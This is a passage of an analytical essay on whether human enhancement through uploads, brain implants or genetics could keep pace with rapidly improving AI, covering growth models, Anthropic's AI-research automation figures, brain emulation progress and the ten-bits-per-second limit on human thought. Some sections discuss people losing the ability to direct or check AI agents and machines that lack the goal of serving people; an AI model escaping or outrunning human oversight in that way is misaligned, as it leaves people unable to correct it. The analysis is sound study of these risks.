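Hanson offers one way round the timing problem. In 2008 he thought copying human brains offered the best chance of human-level machines within a century. The first such machines would then be uploaded people, so enhancement could not come too late for them. It could still come too late for nearly everyone else, because developers would train a few uploads intensely and copy the best of them in huge numbers. Hanson expected ordinary humans to live off investments if their wages collapsed. His forecast about brain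 copying now looks wrong, because trained AI systems are far ahead of brain emulation.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to extending such a table of growth eras to a new technology. It argues that to predict what a huge nuclear bomb would do to New York, a sensible person would reason from what bombs do, not from the trend in past explosions. The objection is fair, because two well-documented transitions are a very small sample. Hanson's argument against a runaway project doesn't depend on the table, but it does assume that innovators share their work. That assumption is weaker than it was, because in August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best released one and did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

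Good only guessed whether the gains from self-improvement would shrink. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) still treats these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as an open question.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But he doubts that their growth would keep accelerating until they were as far above people as people are above mice. In a popular model of such growth from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim so unusual needs very strong evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

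He argues that research gets harder over time because the easy discoveries are made first. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years or so from 1971 to 2014, but the effort needed to sustain that pace rose eighteenfold. Bottlenecks also slow progress. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets only ten times faster. There are physical limits too, since transistors are already not much larger than atoms and chips overheat. Exponential growth in computing power has also produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasting and several other tasks.

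Thorstad's fishing argument, that ideas get harder to find once the easy ones are taken, is a good argument against an intelligence explosion that continues forever. But firms kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip for four decades by hiring more researchers and spending more money. AI systems that can do research would add researchers far faster than universities do. Whether progress then slows depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and Thorstad's historical examples all come from periods when the workforce was human.

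Thorstad's point about linear gains depends partly on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and Anthropic offers one, the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, a 180-fold increase in two years. But the measure covers only software work, and a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as hard.

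Even if Thorstad is right, machines might still surpass people comfortably before their progress slowed. He allows that falling returns may not much hinder research that goes only a little way beyond current knowledge. An explosion that stopped at a hundredfold would leave behind people who could not be enhanced even twofold. Bottlenecks would also slow enhancement, which needs clinical trials like any other medicine. His objections count heavily against the arrival of vastly superhuman machines within months, but they give much less reason to expect that people could catch up.

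### A worked race

A simplified race shows how the timing matters. Let machine ability equal that of an ordinary person at year 0, and then double every *d* years. After *T* years it is 2^(*T*/*d*) times the human level. Suppose people receive a single improvement at that moment, which multiplies their ability by *k*. They draw level only if

*k* ≥ 2^(*T*/*d*).

If machines start level with people and double in ability every year, an upgrade that takes ten years must multiply human ability by a factor *k* of at least 1,024 for people to catch up. If *k* is exactly 1,024, people draw level only for an instant, and a year later the machines are twice as able as people.

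The result changes drastically with the shape of the growth. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes a much faster pattern, taken from earlier writers, that starts with computing speeds doubling every two years of work. Once machines do the work, each doubling halves the time to the next. The intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. A smooth curve through these doublings gives an ability of 4/(4 − *T*), which becomes infinite at year 4.

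| Growth of machine ability after parity | Upgrade needed after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| The same amount each year, equal to one ordinary person | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Doubling every two years | 1.4 | 2.8 | 32 |
| Doubling every year | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Each doubling twice as quick as the last | 1.3 | 4 | None is enough |

After three years, people would need less enhancement to keep up in the most explosive row than under plain yearly doubling. Most of the increase in what they would need comes in the final months, so a gentle start would not show that there was still plenty of time for enhancement.

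People might also be able to improve repeatedly. Suppose that after the first upgrade their ability doubles every *e* years. If *e* equals *d*, they never close the gap, but it stops widening. If *e* is longer than *d*, they fall further behind. If *e* is shorter, they catch up eventually, and the number of years this takes after the first upgrade is

(*T*/*d* − log₂ *k*) / (1/*e* − 1/*d*).

With *d* = 1, *T* = 10, a first upgrade that doubles ability, and a further doubling every six months, people need another nine years to catch up with the machines. They start that period 512 times less able than the machines and would have to get through it unharmed. Voss's reply casts doubt on whether *e* could be shorter than *d*, because anyone who found a way to double human ability every six months would presumably try it on machines. Uploads have the best chance of keeping *e* equal to *d*, since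 they could run on the same chips as the machines.

A slower explosion helps only if the pace of enhancement doesn't depend on the machines' progress. Suppose people must wait for machines to do the necessary brain research, and the machines can finish it only after ten doublings. Then *k* must be 1,024 whether those doublings take a decade or a month. Sandberg's soft takeoff avoids this problem because people in it augment themselves without waiting for superior machines.

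If the upgrade arrives before year 0, people have a lead, but a short one. If machines double in ability every year, making people twice as able gives them one extra year, and making them a thousand times as able gives them about ten. A year could still be valuable if people used it to make the machines safe. Enhancement would then be a way to prepare for the explosion rather than to keep pace with it, and an activist could accept that.

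### What a single scale hides

In the race, ability is a single number, but no real mind's ability can be reduced to one. Calculators have been millions of times faster than people at arithmetic for decades, but they have not taken control of anything. Thorstad similarly argues that intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, since computers would then have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Nobody knows what it would mean for a person to become 1,024 times as able, so the table shows how a delay compounds but not how many years people have. People might also stay in charge of machines that beat them at most things, as long as they kept some skill or legal power that the machines needed.

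Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, distinguishes speed from intelligence. He imagines giving more computing power to a virtual world full of uploads, and argues that neither the uploads nor people outside would witness an intelligence explosion. If the uploads and their surroundings sped up equally, the uploads would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. People outside would see the uploads' activity speed up until they could no longer follow it. Eventually it might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

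An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience ten calendar years as ten thousand, which is long enough to learn nearly anything a human mind can learn. The extra speed would overcome the handicap of slow neurons, but it would not close any gap in the quality of thought between the upload and a superintelligent machine, just as, Hutter observes, people differ from dogs in more than speed. Only people who had already been uploaded would benefit from the speed. For everyone else, Hutter thinks brain–computer interfaces would work only for a while, because only the artificial part could grow.

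Hutter also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit, in which case being late would matter much less. In noughts and crosses, no player can do better than perfect play, so someone who masters the game today plays as well as someone who mastered it years ago. If intelligence were limited in the same way, people enhanced long after the machines could still reach the machines' level, provided they had been allowed to live. Hutter doubts that humans are already near such a limit. He adds that even a tiny difference near the top might decide who wins, as split seconds do in sport.

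### How much AI research AI already does

If year 0 is when machines do AI research without people, it has not yet arrived. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how close machines are. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Before each release, Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up a small AI training program. In May 2025 its model made the program run about three times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer model made it run 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

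Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open safety problem, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between a poor supervisor and perfect training that each team closed. Two people closed 23 percent in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

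Choosing what to work on is still the machines' main weakness. Anthropic tested this on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. A model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and a second model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. The best model in November 2025 made the better choice 51 percent of the time, and the best model in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so these scores don't show that models have better judgement than researchers, and the rise over five months is more informative than either score.

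The productivity figures need a larger discount. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and says its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* complained that the company had not made clear publicly what its fourfold figure meant. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave weak evidence, partly because people are bad at estimating such effects. It asked for a larger sample.

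Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Producing eight times as much code without doubling the speed of research is about what we would expect from Thorstad's bottlenecks, because experiments still need computing time and people still have to read what AI writes.

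In September, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). It rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*, 2026). Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged its new model Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

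These numbers come from a company with reasons both to impress investors and to reassure regulators. On balance, they suggest that current AI systems are fast assistants that still depend on people for direction. That leaves time for enhancement, but perhaps less than the time until AI can replace every researcher. METR criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Machines could then be improving far faster than any medical programme could enhance people, while people still nominally ran the laboratory.

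### How far brain emulation has come

Uploading is the form of enhancement most likely to keep up with superintelligent machines, but it is a long way off. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), researchers must record a brain's activity while the animal is alive, slice and image the brain after death to map its wiring, and build a computer model that reproduces the brain's behavior through the same internal processes. A language model trained on someone's diary would not meet the last requirement. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up.

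| Animal | Neurons, roughly | Progress by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete wiring map; models with simulated bodies reproduce particular behaviours |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brains imaged, with corrections to the wiring map under way |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Several complete wiring maps; whole-brain models reproduce known circuit activity |
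| Mouse | 70 million | Activity recorded from about one million neurons in the cortex; no complete map |
| Human | 86 billion | Simulations of nearly this size, but with simplified neurons and no individual's wiring |

The largest simulations, which run 86 billion simplified neurons on a cluster of chips, show that hardware is nearly big enough to simulate a human brain. They do not copy any particular person's brain, because nobody has the data to do so. Even in small animals, no method has recorded the individual electrical pulses of more than 90 percent of a brain's neurons at once.

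The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. At that price, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Another fall of the same proportion would bring a human brain down to about $52 billion, though mammalian neurons may cost more to trace because they are larger and more tangled than a fish's. Even a finished map would not be enough to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call working out what a circuit does from its structure alone an unsolved problem, and nobody yet knows which biological details an emulation can safely leave out.

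Few people are working on any of this. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated directly to brain emulation. More than twice as many AI company employees signed the July statement on pacing.

Much of the fall in cost came from AI software that traces neurons through the images, so better AI should bring uploading closer. But this also makes uploading depend on progress in the machines that uploads are supposed to keep up with. Human uploading therefore looks likely to arrive after AI can do most research by itself, unless AI developers slow down for a long time. Genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up, and a child conceived in 2026 would not begin a research career until the late 2040s. Some patients already have brain implants, so implants are the most likely of the three to be ready in time.

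## Whether brain–computer interfaces would let people keep up

Patients already use brain implants to move cursors and to speak. Transhumanists have two main ideas about how such devices could help people keep up with superintelligence. Musk wants a faster connection between people and their computers. Kurzweil wants to extend the brain itself, so that people do part of their thinking on computers. If the limit is how fast the brain can think, a faster connection will not help much, but extra thinking capacity might.

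### Kurzweil's extended cortex

Kurzweil gave the latest version of his plan in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book. He expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029. In the 2030s, he thinks, microscopic robots will travel through the blood vessels into the brain and connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, to artificial neurons in the cloud. He dates the Singularity to 2045 and expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by then.

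In Kurzweil's account, the neocortex recognises patterns in a hierarchy, with simple shapes and sounds at the bottom and abstractions such as humour at the top. As our ancestors' brains grew, they gained more layers at the top, and with them language, art and science. The size of the skull eventually stopped this growth, but it would not limit artificial layers in the cloud. He thinks the thoughts these layers produced would feel like a person's own, since people already don't notice which neurons produce their ideas.

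By Kurzweil's dates, machines will reach the human level several years before people can connect to them. If the connection came in 2035 and machine ability doubled every year from 2029, the machines would by then be 64 times as able as an unaided person. The added cortex, like an upload, could improve as fast as the machines, but almost all of a person's thinking would then happen outside the original brain.

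Nobody has built robots like the ones Kurzweil describes. In September 2026, *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) reported that Kurzweil had just joined a startup that wants to avoid skull surgery. Its users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, and magnetic coils in a cap would drive them. Even if this works, such particles are much simpler than robots that link individual neurons to a data centre.

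### Musk's bandwidth argument

Musk's argument for brain implants has four premises:

1. People already have a digital extension of themselves, in their phones, computers and online accounts.
2. The weak point is the slow link between the person and this extension, especially for output, which mostly goes through the fingers.
3. A fast enough link would turn the person and the machine into one system.
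4. That system would act on the person's will.

Elon Musk was making most of this argument by 2016, when he told a technology conference that people without a brain–computer link might end up as the house cats of superintelligent machines. He founded Neuralink the same year. In Dubai in 2017, he said that computers can exchange a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. In 2018 he said that communicating through fingers is "just too slow."

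In 2026 Musk predicted that humans would become a tiny share of all intelligence, and said that they should be "along for the ride". The phrase implies that humans would not be in control, so he seems to have given up the premise that the combined system would act on the person's will. The change was gradual, since he had used nearly the same words at Neuralink's public launch in 2019, when he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind unless they had a fast connection to it.

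Phones and computers plausibly extend people's abilities, since most people now keep their appointments and much of their memory on them. It is less plausible that a faster connection alone would make a person and a machine into one system. Two computers joined by a very fast cable are still two computers, and either can keep working if somebody unplugs the other. The argument for brain–computer interfaces fails before this question arises if the slow connection between people and machines is not what holds people back.

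### Ten bits per second

Musk's figure of ten bits per second is about right, but the fingers may not be what limits the rate. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of human performance from most of a century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about ten bits per second whatever they are doing. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The method is to count how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring differences that don't affect the task.

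An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the total. Typists also depend on the predictability of English, and slow down drastically when copying random characters.

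People are not much faster when they don't use their fingers, which suggests that fingers are not the bottleneck. Speech at the rate recommended for presentations carries about 13 bits per second, only slightly more than typing. Zheng and Meister also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded, who study the cube before they start turning it. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube with roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which is 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. Such competitors usually divide their time about equally between studying and turning, whereas they would spend most of it turning if hands were much slower than minds.

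| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

These figures, which Zheng and Meister compiled, vary by a factor of ten, so "ten bits per second" is a rough order of magnitude. Some of the variation comes from how researchers count bits. A sentence carries fewer bits if the researcher assumes that the listener can predict much of it, which is why one estimate for speech is 13 and another is 39. But every figure in the table is far below the rate at which the senses take in information. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about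 1.6 billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of it.

Matt Angle, who runs the brain-implant company Paradromics, accepts that the limit exists, even though he competes with Neuralink and has a commercial reason to look for a higher number. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he puts it at under 50 bits per second across a wide range of tasks.

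Musk believes that much more is going on in his head than he can communicate. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and mistakes this for being able to do them all at once. People actually do them one after another. Even chess grandmasters, who would gain a great deal by examining several lines of play at once, consider them one by one. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate with a computer through the implant at about ten bits per second.

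The estimate does not quite prove that an implant would be useless. Boxuan Jiang, a biomedical engineer, points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), he leaves open whether the brain has a faster inner stream of plans or meanings, but he doubts that one runs thousands of times faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control a body. Mammal brains have grown several thousandfold over evolutionary history while their main rhythms have stayed at nearly the same frequencies, perhaps because muscles still contract at much the same speed.

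### What implants have achieved

Neuralink's best result seems at first to refute Zheng and Meister. In October 2026 the company announced that one trial participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, which it said was faster than most people without a disability can manage. According to Neuralink (2024), its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, set a record of 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and later reached 8.0.

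The score measures how quickly and accurately somebody can select targets on a grid. The usual formula for such tests is

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds,

where *N* is the number of squares. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 11.32 means slightly more than one correct square per second. The computer chooses the target and the person only has to hit it. The bits therefore describe how precisely the person can point, and would be the same if the person had nothing to say.

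The participant's 11.32 bits per second would convey much less information as written English. If sustained on a 30-key on-screen keyboard, that rate would produce about 2.3 characters a second, or 28 words a minute. At one bit per character of English, that is only 2.3 bits per second. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes an implant that reached about 22 words a minute. Both typing speeds are well below an advanced typist's 120 words a minute, although word prediction could raise them.

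The comparison with able-bodied people also depends on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse scored about 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, but on a different pointing task from Neuralink's. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга*, warns against direct comparisons for this reason.

Neuralink's improvement in reliability may matter more to patients than the record. Signals from individual neurons drift, so the software that translates them gradually becomes less accurate. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of brain recordings to find stable patterns. Antipov reports that some users now need about ten minutes of recalibration a week, down from ten minutes a day.

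Speech implants have made similar progress. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, who used his implant independently every day for two years. The implant gave him back an ability that most people have, but nobody has yet used one to think or communicate much faster than a healthy person.

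Brain implants can transmit information much faster than people can produce messages. Paradromics (2026) reports an implant that transmitted about 202 bits per second from one sheep's brain and 230 from another's. The company played sounds to the sheep and measured how well the recordings identified each sound. These rates do not measure communication, because the sheep had not chosen the sounds and had no message to send. Jiang distinguishes between what a device can decode from a brain and what a person has selected and confirmed, and better electrodes speed up only the decoding.

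Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, wants to reach far more of the brain without inserting anything that could damage brain tissue. It launched in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Existing electrodes reach at most a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres, with a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre. Merge plans to put proteins into neurons that would make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect.

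The company had no device to show at its launch. Some of its founders had worked at Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that had presented evidence that ultrasound could take readings from much deeper in the brain than electrodes could. The proteins would probably need a gene therapy, and no existing one spreads widely enough through the brain. Making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, said it would "probably take many years".

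OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that AI would help interpret the user's intent from "limited and noisy signals". This could make an interface much more pleasant to use. But if the AI guesses most of the message, the output can speed up without the person contributing any more to it.

### One person and a hundred agents

The implants would have to close a large gap. At 10 bits per second, a person would produce 576,000 bits in a 16-hour waking day. At one bit per character and five characters per word, that is about 115,000 words, the length of a long novel, and hardly anyone could keep up that pace for a whole day.

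A hundred AI agents that each write 50 words a second together produce 432 million words a day, 3,750 times as much as the person. Reading is faster than writing, but at 45 bits per second for 16 hours the person could read only about 518,000 words, or roughly one in every 830 that the agents wrote.

A faster brain–computer link would not let a person direct a machine any faster if the brain is the limit. Suppose a person can form and choose thoughts at rate *B*, and the link can carry them at rate *C*. The person can then direct the machine no faster than the smaller of the two rates. If *B* is 10 bits per second, raising *C* from 10 to 1,000 or to a trillion leaves the limit at 10. A faster link helps only when *C* is below *B*, as it is for a paralysed patient.

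The LessWrong post *Most Frontier Employee Work in 2028 Will Be Done Through Brain-Computer Interfaces* (programjames, 2026) makes a more careful case for implants. It accepts the limit of ten bits per second but argues that people waste much of it translating their intuitions into words or code. An AI researcher may need hours to write the specification for an experiment, mostly to work out the wording. If a model wrote the specification and read the researcher's reactions from a brain scanner, the job might take minutes.

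This is plausible, since explaining an idea can take longer than having it. But Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here too, because the rest of the thinking would take as long as before. People could match the hundred agents this way only if translation now took up 99.97 percent of their effort. Cutting a three-hour job to five minutes is a 36-fold gain, which would still leave the agents about a hundred times ahead, and their owners could buy more.

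The comparison exaggerates the gap in one way, because much of what agents write is repetitive intermediate steps that nobody needs to read. A word from a person who knows what they want may matter more than a million words of it. So people may still be able to direct the agents even though they cannot follow everything the agents do.

### Putting information into the brain

People might also keep up by taking in information faster. In the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that brain implants would help much with this. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the benefits of an implant from a device outside the body. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex has evolved to make sense of them. An implant could deliver more data, but the brain already has trouble understanding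 the data it receives.

Bostrom also argued that each person's brain stores a concept such as "horse" in its own pattern of connections, so nobody could copy the concept from one brain and paste it into another. Decoders such as Neuralink's have since reduced this problem for reading information out of a brain, because they can learn one person's patterns. But while software can check a decoder's output against what the person was trying to do, it has no easy way to check whether the person has understood what it writes into their brain.

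Writing information to the brain is still very crude. Takashi Kozai, who studies why brain implants fail, compares electrical stimulation to trying to send one office a request by putting a charge on the wires to every office in the building. In *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, Kozai (2026) reports that when researchers stimulate the part of the brain that handles touch in the hand, people feel buzzing from one electrode and tapping from the next. When researchers stimulate the visual areas, people see separate spots of light that do not form a picture.

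Better electrodes might help, but they would not make it easy to load a skill. In Jiang's example, copying a concert pianist's brain activity would help only if the recipient's hands, muscles, hearing and habits of correction matched the pianist's. Stimulation might make practice more effective, but the learner would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write facts and abstract ideas directly into the brain, which is what someone trying to follow a superintelligence would need most.

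Suppose an implant could send signals both ways without limit or distortion. If a person had to understand a superintelligent machine's plan before deciding on it, the machine would have to wait, because people make judgements slowly. If the person passed the signals on without understanding them, the brain would contribute no judgement and would only relay the signals, which a wire could do faster and more reliably.

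### Directing machines with few bits

Slow judgements might be enough, because picking one plan out of a billion takes only about 30 bits, which a person can supply in three seconds. A paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as Zheng and Meister's example "Siri: sip beer", and leave the robot to work out how to move the arm. Jiang thinks ordinary behaviour works similarly. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, and trained movements, reflexes and the cube's mechanism do the rest.

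Short commands work because the person giving them and the system carrying them out already share most of the relevant knowledge. A robot told to give someone a drink of beer has to know what beer is, where the person's mouth is and that it shouldn't spill any. Thirty bits can pick one plan out of a billion only if somebody has already drawn up the list, and whoever draws it up has far more influence over the outcome than the person who chooses from it. A superintelligent machine that understood people well and had the goal of serving them could do a great deal with ten bits per second, but a faster connection would not give that goal to a machine that lacked it.

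Checking the work also takes more information than choosing it. Suppose each of a hundred agents asks its owner one yes-or-no question a minute, with 50 words of background. Anyone could send the answers, which come to at most 1.7 bits per second. But the background comes to 5,000 words a minute, about nine times the fastest reading rate in Zheng and Meister's table. The owner would run out of time to understand the questions long before answering speed became a problem, so an implant that sent the answers faster wouldn't help.

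The reply that goals take few bits to express supports the idea that humans can direct machines, but it undermines Musk's reason for wanting implants. A keyboard or a telephone can already carry a few bits, and if good direction needs millions, the brain cannot supply them through any cable. Implants make a large difference only between these extremes, where people know what they want but lose time expressing it, or where an injury stops them from expressing it at all.

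An implant might still give a machine information that its user had not expressed. Jiang describes high-bandwidth implants as probes that could pick up attention, fatigue, emotion and the brain's reaction to an error, sometimes before the person acts. An AI assistant could notice that its user was uneasy about a plan and ask why. This would give it more information about the user than ten bits per second of deliberate instruction. However, the brain also prepares words and actions that the person then decides against. Only the person can confirm which signals represent what they want, and they can do so only at the usual speed.

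### *Phase Lock*

Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (October 2026) makes the fullest recent case for the importance of brain–computer interfaces. It starts from what he calls "the bandwidth problem": AI is becoming more capable, but people's ability to direct, understand and govern it is not growing to match, and they are trying to steer it with keyboards and clicks. This is broader than Musk's complaint about slow fingers, because it includes the difficulty of understanding what the machines do.

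Pugnet distinguishes two ways of keeping AI in line with human wishes. "Alignment-by-control" constrains the machine from outside, which he thinks can work for the next few years. "Alignment-by-integration" connects human values and intentions to the machine directly, and he thinks only this will last. He calls the time people have left to set the terms of integration the "Phase Lock Window". It closes once AI becomes too powerful to steer, and humans then lose their say permanently.

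He wants to use brain–computer interfaces to study the brain and show engineers how an aligned intelligence is built, to collect data from which AI can learn human values, and to increase the bandwidth between mind and machine. The limit of ten bits per second is an objection only to the third purpose. Researchers could record brains for years and train models on the recordings, however slowly people think. But a model trained this way might learn about human values without adopting them.

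The existing recordings are not very promising for this purpose. Neuralink collected its 50,000 hours from people trying to operate computers. Implants for cursor control usually go into the motor cortex, which directs movement, so the data probably contain much more information about where people wanted the pointer to go than about what they value. Recording from the whole brain would be more informative, but the devices that might do it are only as far along as Merge Labs's. If humans will keep control for only a few years, as Pugnet believes, and Merge's technology will take many, they may lose control before integration is possible.

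Pugnet also hopes that interfaces will eventually increase the bandwidth of the mind itself, which brings his view close to Kurzweil's. That is the right goal if the brain is the bottleneck, because extending the cortex might speed up thought, which a faster connection to a computer cannot do. But nobody knows what limits the brain's speed. Zheng and Meister point out that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about ten bits per second, as much as the behaviour of the whole person, and they know of no good explanation for why the thinking part of the brain needs so many neurons to achieve so little. Until neuroscientists find one, engineers who want to make people think a thousand times faster will not know which part of the brain to extend.

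## Whether the human part of a human–machine system would last

Even if engineers overcame every limit on the connection between brains and computers, a merged system might lose its human part. The human part will last only if it contributes something, which is the second of the four conditions, or if a law or the machine's owner protects it.

The human part of a merged system could disappear even if nobody who had merged wanted to remove themselves. People can hand tasks to the machine one at a time, each for a good reason, until they have nothing left to do. Those who keep their tasks may lose their customers to rivals who hand them over.

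### Bostrom's outsourced minds

Bostrom described how this could happen to uploads in a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*. An upload is software, so it could rent other software to do parts of its thinking. It might start with arithmetic, because a specialist firm's module does the accounts faster and with fewer mistakes. Next it might rent a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it might rent a module that reads its goals and makes its decisions for it. Each step makes the upload more productive, and no single step obviously kills anyone. But the process could end with specialised modules trading with one another and no person among them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a world of this kind that is rich and technologically brilliant.

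Some uploads would prefer to keep thinking for themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables as a hobby. They might enjoy it, but they would be less efficient than the uploads that outsourced their thinking, and would lose ground over time.

The argument depends on mental abilities being cleanly separable, but in people they often rely on each other. A translator who knows nothing about medicine translates medical papers badly, however good their grammar. Bostrom allows that bundles of abilities roughly like a human mind might be the most efficient arrangement, but he sees no strong reason to expect it. His argument also depends on the modules, taken together, lacking whatever makes a life matter, such as consciousness. This could be false, since nobody has a tested theory of which systems are conscious.

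He also assumes that competition is fierce and that nobody limits it. Weaker competition could have the same effect if it lasted long enough. Suppose uploads that keep their minds whole own 99 percent of all wealth, but the outsourcers' wealth grows 1 percent faster each year. The outsourcers would catch up after about 460 years, or in less than six months if the whole economy ran a thousand times faster.

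However, the whole-minded uploads could be far richer by then than when they started, even with a smaller share of the economy, because the economy would have grown. They would die out only if the outsourcers took, or bid up the price of, something the uploads needed to survive, such as energy or computing power. Bostrom's argument therefore gives much more reason to think that whole minds would lose influence than that they would disappear.

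### What a slow human step costs

Biological people who merged with machines would have a more immediate problem, because the machine would often have to wait for them. This is a bottleneck of the kind that Thorstad described. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, gives its cost. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that people must still do at human speed, and let machines do the rest *s* times faster. Then

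overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

If people must do 5 percent of the work and machines do the rest 1,000 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. A project that used to take 100 hours would take five hours of human work and less than six minutes of machine work. Even infinitely fast machines could not raise the speed-up above 20.

A rival that lets machines do everything has no such limit. If machines can also do the human step 1,000 times faster, the rival finishes the whole project in six minutes.

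| Share of work at human speed | Speed-up with machines 1,000 times faster | Highest possible speed-up | How many times faster a rival with no human step would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 2 | 500 |
| 5 percent | 19.6 | 20 | 51 |
| 1 percent | 91 | 100 | 11 |
| 0.1 percent | 500 | 1,000 | 2 |
| None | 1,000 | No limit | 1 |

The system with a 5 percent human step is already close to its maximum speed, so better machines barely help it, but the rival gets their full benefit. To keep up, the merged system would have to give the person less and less to do. Speeding up the person instead would be hard if the brain really is limited to about ten bits per second.

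The calculation counts only time, so it doesn't show whether the human step is worth keeping. Suppose a human review costs $500 in wages and delay, and a serious mistake would cost $100,000. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by more than half a percentage point. But better machines make fewer mistakes for the reviewer to catch, and when they also work faster, the delay costs more.

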